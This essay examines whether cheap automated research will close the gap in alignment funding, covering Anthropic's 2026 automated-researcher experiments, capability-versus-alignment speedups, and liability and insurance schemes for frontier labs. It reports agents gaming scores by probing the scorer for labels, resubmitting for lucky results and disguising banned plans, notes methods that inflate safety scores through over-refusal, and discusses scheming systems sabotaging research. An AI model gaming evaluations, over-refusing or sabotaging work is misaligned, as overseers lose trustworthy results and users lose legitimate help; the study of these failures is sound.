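The weaker motives would matter less if research on everyday failures also prevented the dangerous ones, which could happen if both have the same causes. An agent that ignores a customer's spending limit and one that evades its developer's controls might both have learned to put finishing a task ahead of obeying restrictions, and one training method might fix both. But if the dangerous model behaves well whenever it expects someone to check, a method tested only on visible mistakes could leave its behavior unchanged the rest of the time.

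## The view that cheap automated research will close the gap

The lab in the last example turned down a $10 million project to detect concealed objectives because it would gain only $3.5 million from the results. If AI agents could do the project for $2 million, the lab would go ahead, even though it would still bear only 0.5 percent of the losses from a catastrophe. Some alignment researchers think automation will make much of their research this cheap, and Anthropic tested part of the idea in two experiments in 2026.

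### The abundance argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A lab funds a project if its own gain exceeds the cost. When research is expensive, a lab that counts little of the benefit turns down many worthwhile projects. When research is cheap, it turns down few.
2. Alignment research is expensive largely because it needs specialists, who are scarce.
3. AI agents can do much of the specialists' work, and anyone can get more agents by paying for more computing power.
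4. Even a lab that counts little of the benefit will therefore buy a great deal of research. So will foundations and universities that could never have hired a large team.

Society should also buy more research when the price falls, so more research doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap.

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one, and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, according to AXRP's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI later disbanded the team. Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic and made an updated case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026).

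Leike accepts that models may lack research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth trying, but thinks quantity can make up for it. Agents could try many ideas, discard the dull results and replicate the interesting ones several times. This works best if a computer can score each attempt, and Leike lists several areas where that is possible, including automated audits that score how well a finished model behaves and automated attacks that score the safeguards meant to contain a misaligned model.

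The gains from AI tools were modest until recently. In an informal poll in late 2025, managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep the tools. Even at 25 percent, the tools would make each person only a third more productive, which is useful but doesn't make research cheap. An earlier essay, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, argued that AI could already run many safety processes designed by people, but doubted that it could do research, which includes coming up with the ideas. In Anthropic's experiments, the agents had to come up with the ideas themselves.

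### Nine agents and one score

The first experiment, which Anthropic published in April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one can teach it. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The teacher labeled the training examples, with many mistakes, and the student had to learn from those labels.

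The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*student* − *teacher*) / (*ceiling* − *teacher*).

Here *student* is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from the weak one, *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student is right 75 percent of the time, and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

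Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting point, and they shared findings and code. After 800 hours of combined work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents and the computing cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

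The agents were cheap by the hour but not in total. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its August experiment. At that rate, the two people's time would cost about $16,800 for eight-hour days, so the agents got a much better result for roughly the same money. Part of the agents' advantage may come from the setup, because the people only tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones.

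### Gaming the score

Some of the agents' methods raised the score without solving the problem. On a math version of the task, one agent skipped the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer to each question, which was usually correct. On a coding version, where the student had to predict whether programs worked, agents ran the programs instead.

Agents also worked out correct labels from the scoring system by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose. Another trick was to train the same model from many random starting points and keep the one that happened to score highest.

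Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the experiment, says the company detected and disqualified entries like these. But Wen and colleagues had predicted none of them, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

The agents could make unlimited submissions, which let them tune their methods to the test questions, so the score of 0.97 may be too high. Tests on new tasks are more informative. The best method scored 0.94 on math but only 0.47 on coding, though that coding score was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. Another leading method scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding.

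The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic sells, using the company's own training system. The method improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the experiment doesn't show how the 0.97 method would perform on a production model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method poorly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit quirks of the models and data on which they were developed.

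### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment covered problems closer to those of deployed models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehavior in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated the following steps:

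1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then chose a method to try.
2. It wrote a short paper explaining the method before seeing any results.
3. A separate AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking, such as training on the benchmarks or copying the behavior of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents.

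The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks per failure. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score 40 percent, while an ordinary average would give 57 percent. If a method made no progress on one benchmark, its overall score was zero.

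The experiment's first release, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had a more confident title. It gives these results for the best method on each failure:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | States things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
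| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
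| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The methods also did better than the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For almost every failure, they also passed a test with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model writes scenarios meant to make the target misbehave and a judge model grades the conversation.

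The results depended on having several benchmarks. When a team of agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that one but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

More searching may also stop producing better methods. Petri grades misbehavior from 1 to 10. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the rankings scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only two failures, but it suggests that the additional agent-hours may mostly have improved the benchmark scores.

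### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

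This comparison favors the agents. They got a score after every attempt and could try again, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and people closed 20 percent. The 85 percent is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20 percent is an average of all the human ideas. The agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

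Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. In April, giving agents different starting points had helped, but those were only vague suggestions. On problems like these, scarce specialists may no longer be needed to come up with methods.

### Cheating and side effects

An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

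The methods also had side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability, but their check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A lab's customers would probably notice, so the lab might not use the methods as they are.

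A model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long test on a model with 32 billion parameters, the method with the highest safety score made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed a check for excessive refusals scored less than half as high. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a model that looked safer but was less useful.

### A test on an Anthropic model

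Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could help align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent.

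The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure, but that procedure has to address more than the ten failures in the test. The early model had already received some training on alignment-related data. The agent was also optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

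This is still better evidence than the attempt on Sonnet 4, because the agent worked directly on a large production model and got a substantial improvement. It suggests that agents may need to do their research on the model they are meant to fix.

### What the hourly price leaves out

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than one person working for eight hours at $150 an hour. But the $4 covers only the fees for running the agent's model. The $22 an hour in the April experiment also included computing for training, so the two figures don't show that agents became five times cheaper between April and August.

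The omitted computing cost is minor for small models. At 30 minutes per attempt, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one chip. But each week-long test on larger models used 12 agents with eight Nvidia H100 chips apiece, or about 16,100 chip-hours. At roughly $1.90 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $31,000, compared with about $8,000 for the agents at $4 an hour each.

The $1.90 comes from a comparison by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reported in a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Patel argues that computing will get more expensive as AI improves, because a chip that could do a software engineer's job would be worth far more to rent. Such a chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. At that rate, the chips for the week-long test would cost about $460,000. An agent that needed one chip would cost about $29 an hour, still well below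 the $150 for a person. But the saving would be much smaller than it looks today.

People also have to build the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, which for 30 benchmarks would come to about 1,500 items. If each item took two minutes, the reading would cost $7,500 at $150 an hour, compared with $9,600 for the agents in all ten main runs. As models improve, researchers have to keep replacing benchmarks that have become too easy.

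People also have to check the results of automated research. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken, which supports the abundance argument. But they expect future methods to become harder to verify if agents optimize only for a score. The agents in the August experiment already produced more methods than people could rerun, so Chen and colleagues relied on AI monitors and the short papers the agents wrote.

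### Buying research from outside the labs

If research becomes cheap enough, people outside the labs could pay for it too. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an essay by a member of Apollo Research, proposes grants that grow as long as the results justify them. A team might start with $5 million, including $3 million for computing. If a graph showed that more spending produced more safety, the funder would provide $14 million and then $108 million, including $100 million to scale up the automated work.

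Such grants would avoid part of the spillover problem, because recipients would have to publish enough detail for others to use their methods. The grants would also depend heavily on how safety is measured. The author suggests, for example, counting the seriously misaligned features that automated tools find inside a model, as long as a human expert agrees that they are serious and varied. The author accepts that teams might game such measures and thinks funders should then stop the program, but a funder could spend millions before discovering the problem.

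Anthropic has released the code for both experiments, so outsiders can already repeat them. Such checks are useful partly because Anthropic sells the models it tested and has an interest in good results. However, outsiders usually have to work on open models, and the failed attempt on Sonnet 4 suggests that methods they find there may not work on a frontier developer's model. The more successful test on Opus 4.8 needed access that only Anthropic could give.

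### Where an automatic score exists

The abundance argument is fairly convincing for problems with a good automatic score. Suppose a week-long test costs $40,000 for agents and chips. A lab that bears 0.5 percent of the cost of a catastrophe would pay for the test if it reduced the total expected cost by at least $8 million. In the three-lab example, $8 million is less than a millionth of the initial expected cost. A lab might still underestimate the risk or prefer to use its chips for something else, but free riding would no longer be much of a reason to skip the work.

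However, labs already had a commercial reason to fix many of these problems, such as invented facts and leaks of private information. Deception and power seeking are closer to what alignment researchers fear most, but the experiment used simple versions of them. A small model that gives the wrong capital of Australia under pressure is very different from a highly capable model that hides its objectives.

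Many of the harder problems can't be scored reliably, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on them could mislead people even if no agent tried to sabotage it. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. AI can help with this but can't yet replace experienced researchers, and Africa doesn't expect that to change within 18 months. Those researchers become more valuable as the rest of the work gets cheaper.

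Paying for people's time could keep some projects too expensive for a lab. Suppose $4 million of the $10 million project to detect concealed objectives pays for people to define what counts as one and to check the findings. Even if agents did everything else for free, the lab would still turn the project down, because it would gain only $3.5 million from it.

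## The view that automation speeds capability research more than alignment research

AI agents that can do alignment research cheaply can usually do capability research cheaply too. Capability results are often easier to score than alignment results, so agents can try hundreds of ideas without a person reading each one. Capability results are also easier to sell. Some researchers therefore expect automation to leave alignment research further behind capability research, even if labs do far more alignment research than before.

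Suppose a lab has a list of possible projects that cost $10 million each, and it funds every project that would earn more than it costs. Five alignment projects and 50 capability projects qualify. If agents cut the cost to $2 million, 20 alignment projects and 400 capability projects might qualify. The lab would then do four times as much alignment research but eight times as much capability research. Its alignment spending would fall from $50 million to $40 million, while its capability spending would rise from $500 million to $800 million. A lower cost doesn't favor alignment by itself, though it could with a different list of projects.

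The danger depends on how much safety knowledge each advance in capability requires. In the three-lab example, the remaining risk was *h*·e^(−*S*), where *h* is the risk without safety research and *S* is the amount of safety knowledge. If a new generation of models arrives each year and doubles *h*, labs must add ln 2, or about 0.69, units of safety knowledge a year to keep the remaining risk steady.

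If automation doubles the pace of capability research but makes alignment research only 50 percent faster, two generations arrive each year, labs add 1.04 units of knowledge a year, and the remaining risk grows by 41 percent a year. If *h* was 1 percent and research had cut the risk to 0.2 percent, then two years later *h* would be 16 percent and the remaining risk would have doubled to 0.4 percent, even though alignment research was faster than before automation.

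### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which are better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, AI systems help people make AI safer, so people can safely use more capable systems, which do better safety work.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the capability loop, in which more capable models supply more research labor, increasing total research effort and producing still more capable models. Davidson mainly asks whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without any increase in computing power.

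Carlsmith's worst case is that the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on slow, scarce humans. Those humans wouldn't have enough time unless safety turns out to need very little work. Labs could slow capability research, but Carlsmith doubts they will manage a long pause, and so considers it crucial to automate alignment research as well. The goal is an AI system that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build this system.

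Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working, but sees three conditions for success:

1. **Evaluation.** People have to be able to tell good alignment research from bad. Otherwise an AI system might cheat on the tests, or produce work that nobody knows what to make of.
2. **No scheming.** The systems must not be secretly seeking power, or people must find a way to get good research from them anyway. A scheming system could sabotage its research or deliberately do it badly.
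3. **Enough resources.** Labs have to invest enough time, staff, money and computing power. Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts who can give feedback.

Evaluation also matters for capability research, since developers can train a system directly on any score they trust. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that companies that want to automate other work will run into evaluation problems too, and will pay to solve them. But the solutions may come too late if AI automates capability research well before it automates science in general.

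### Scoring ten research areas

In January 2026, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, forecast which areas of AI research would be the first to become ten times as fast. The contributor rated five safety areas and five capability areas from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, where 10 means the factor makes automation most likely to speed up the work. The ratings combine the contributor's judgments with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

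| Factor | Weight | Average for safety | Average for capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor, not computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
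| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scored highest at 7.35. Alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04, because it relies on insight and progress is hard to verify. The two groups' scores overlap, however. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and AI control, or limiting the harm a misaligned model can do, scored 5.78. Both scored higher than the search for better pretraining methods, which scored 5.37 because it needs so much computing power.

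The forecaster spent about a week on the forecast and warns that its conclusions are highly uncertain and sensitive to the weights. The two heaviest factors nearly cancel out. Doubling the weight on computing power would shrink the gap between the averages from 1.24 points to about 0.14. The forecast also leaves out how easily researchers can split up the work and where people slow the work down. The scores suggest only an order, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean a few weeks or several years.

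A formula for research progress shows why computing power matters so much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

With ten times the labor and the same computing power, capability research would be about 3.5 times as fast. If alignment research depends less on computing, with exponents of 0.8 for labor and 0.2 for computing, ten times the labor would make it 6.3 times as fast, and automation would speed it up more than capability research. But if people still have to do so much of the thinking that agents only double the effective labor, alignment research would be only 1.7 times as fast. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a shortage of chips holds back capability research more than a shortage of human judgment holds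 back alignment research.

### How much AI research has sped up

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, estimates that Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

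*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation.

Automating a quarter of a lab's work does not necessarily make the lab a quarter faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that research labor would have to become about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress.

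METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was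 low.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs.

The acceleration also has other possible explanations. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive will buy more computing power, and that counting this extra computing power separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Anthropic may have gotten the same boost a year later.

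OpenAI's data suggest a much larger jump in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's pretraining losses going back to GPT-3.5; the loss measures how badly a model predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

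This doesn't mean that AI made pretraining research seven times as fast. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The loss also leaves out the later reinforcement learning stage, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader capability indexes show no such break, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

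### Nobody has measured the two separately

None of these headline figures compares the speed of alignment research with that of capability research. Anthropic's 26 percent covers all of its AI research and development, while METR's estimate and OpenAI's losses measure how capable the models are. Anthropic does report how it divides its computing power, but that doesn't measure how fast safety research advances. In one week of July, about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

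*Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that existing data may not reveal whether automation accelerates capabilities more than safety. It proposes better metrics, including how researchers spend their time, but tracking them would require companies to cooperate. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

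There is therefore decent evidence that capability research has sped up, and no comparable evidence about alignment research. Alignment may be falling behind, but it may also be speeding up in ways these measures would miss.

### The reply that better models help with both

Some alignment work is about as easy to score as capability work. In Anthropic's August experiment, for example, agents used automatic scores to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models. Carlsmith is optimistic about such empirical research because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because often the only test is for people to think about it. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical part first and using it to develop better ways to evaluate the rest, including methods for detecting scheming.

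More capable models may also improve at the judgment that alignment research needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. If that continues, the shortage of good judgment could ease in both capability and alignment research.

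Even so, it matters which kind of research speeds up first. In one of the forum contributor's scenarios, AI makes capability research ten times as fast in 2030 but doesn't do the same for alignment research until 2032. In those two years, capability research would advance as far as it would in 20 years at its earlier pace. By the time alignment research caught up in speed, it would have to deal with far more capable models.

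The contributor suggests turning more safety problems into ones a computer can score, but warns that tools for automating safety research could also speed up capability research. Another suggestion is for labs to use each new model only for safety research during its first month. If the model made that research ten times as fast, the lab would do ten months of work at the earlier pace in that one month. But it would have to hold back its own capability research during that time, while a competitor might continue.

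## How much of a catastrophe's cost a frontier developer bears

The three-lab example assumed that a lab bears half a percent or less of a catastrophe's cost. That fraction, φ, largely determines how much alignment research a lab will pay for. Nobody has measured φ, but a lab's market value limits it, because a company can't lose more than it has.

### The most a company can lose

Shareholders can lose the whole value of their shares, but the law doesn't normally make them pay a company's debts. A company worth $1 trillion therefore bears at most 1 percent of a $100 trillion loss. This maximum share is much higher for smaller disasters and much lower for human extinction. If each of the world's 8.2 billion lives counts as $10 million, extinction would cost $82,000 trillion, not counting people who would have been born later. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025)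 gives estimates for Hurricane Katrina and for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States.

| Size of the loss | Cost | Most that a $1 trillion company could bear |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 100% |
| Coronavirus pandemic, United States only | $16 trillion | 6% |
| Catastrophe in the three-lab example | $100 trillion | 1% |
| Human extinction | $82,000 trillion | 0.001% |

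Several labs are worth between $1 trillion and $2 trillion. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, and SpaceX, which also develops AI, was worth about $1.95 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion. So for a $100 trillion loss, the ceiling on φ is between 1 and 2 percent for each company.

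The true share is probably lower, because a lab might survive the catastrophe or persuade a court that someone else was responsible. It might also expect a government rescue, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls charity hazard. The figure of half a percent in the three-lab example could easily be right.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Friedman points out that this leaves victims without compensation and gives the company too little reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion could build an emergency shutdown system that would limit a catastrophe to $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion. The lab would go bankrupt either way, so the system would save its shareholders nothing.

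Victims might also receive far less than the company's market value, since much of that value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about enough to cover the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

Once a catastrophe is large enough to ruin a lab, the lab would spend the same amount on research however much larger the catastrophe was. With the risk and research costs of the three-lab example, a lab with $1.75 trillion at stake would spend $28.6 billion, whether the catastrophe cost $100 trillion or killed everyone. Society would want to spend $69 billion to prevent the $100 trillion loss and $136 billion to prevent extinction.

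### What owners and staff would lose

The people who own and run a lab could also lose their lives and their families. Suppose a lab takes into account 10,000 owners and employees, each with four close relatives, and values every life at $10 million. Extinction would cost these people $500 billion, which would raise the lab's stake from $1.75 trillion to $2.25 trillion. In the three-lab example, the lab would spend another $2.5 billion on research, though φ would still be only about 0.003 percent.

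These personal stakes affect a lab's decisions only if the people who have them also have power. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Personal stakes may therefore matter more at Anthropic than at a company that outside shareholders control. They can also favor speed over caution, since a founder who hopes AI will cure a disease they have might want to hurry.

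Concern for strangers could matter far more. If the people in charge valued a stranger's life at $10,000, a thousandth of the $10 million above, their stake would grow by $82 trillion across the world's population, or 47 times Anthropic's market value. Even weak altruism could outweigh every financial motive, as long as competitors and shareholders allowed the lab to act on it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

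Since a lab can't pay for a catastrophe afterward, some legal scholars want to make it pay for the risk beforehand. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system that runs a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

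This award covers the whole risk only if every deployment like this one leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the award would have to be $20 billion. If one in a thousand does, it would have to be $2 trillion, which is more than Anthropic is worth, so the lab would again be unable to pay it in full. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if such warning shots are unlikely. It also works badly if the precautions that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones.

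A 2 percent chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe has an expected cost of $2 trillion, so even an early lawsuit couldn't recover the full amount. But for smaller risks that produce enough near misses, the proposal could bring φ close to 100 percent.

Existing law makes such punitive damages hard to win. Courts normally require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. State courts or legislatures could change these rules. Juries would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, but Weil argues that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, because they make them before a system has failed.

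Weil also wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes no matter how careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, a developer owes nothing if it took reasonable care, which usually means following established practices. If no established method can detect concealed objectives, a developer could ignore the problem without being negligent, but under strict liability it would gain by inventing a method. Strict liability is therefore much better suited to encouraging alignment research.

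### Making the rest of the industry pay

Friedman proposes that if a lab causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Insurers in US states already have a similar arrangement, which pays claims when an insurer fails.

Suppose three labs are worth $1.5 trillion each, and one of them causes $4 trillion of harm. Under ordinary liability, it pays $1.5 trillion and the victims bear the other $2.5 trillion. Under shared liability, the other two labs pay that $2.5 trillion between them. The lab that caused the harm loses the same amount in both cases, but shared liability gives its competitors a strong reason to monitor it.

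The proposal would also give developers a reason to share their safety methods with competitors. As Friedman notes, a competitor that copied an alignment tool would be less likely to cause a catastrophe that the tool's inventor had to pay for. The proposal would therefore address the knowledge spillover as well as the risk externality.

Even under shared liability, the industry can't pay more than it has. Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI are together worth about $5 trillion at the values above, or 5 percent of a $100 trillion loss. If a catastrophe would destroy all three companies anyway, shared liability adds nothing to what they stand to lose.

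Each lab would pay a share based on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this risk from measures such as the lab's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. These would be easy to check, but they mostly measure size. A lab that doubled its alignment research would owe just as much, so the formula would also need to measure how careful a lab is.

A lab might also take more risks if it expected its competitors to pay. Friedman's simplest solution is to charge competitors only after the responsible lab has run out of money. But this could destroy a lab that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less careful company buy what was left of it. The law could instead charge competitors before that point and treat their payments as loans. Friedman also argues that labs already take too much risk at the public's expense, and that competitors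 would be better able than the public to stop them.

### Insurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurance premiums make a lab pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, while it still has money. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A lab that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself couldn't deploy the model. If insurers charged less for safer models, labs would have a reason to invest in safety research even if no accident ever happened.

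Such policies may not be available. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic has warned investors that losses from a catastrophe could be beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers reduce harm only if their inspections, prices and conditions more than offset this loss of care.

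The study therefore recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, an insurer the developers own together. Each developer would then have a financial interest in the others' safety, and the mutual could fund joint research. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. They would work as follows:

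1. Investors put money into a fund that holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
3. If a catastrophe specified in the contract occurs, the fund pays for part of the damage, and the investors lose that money.
4. If none occurs, the investors get their money back.

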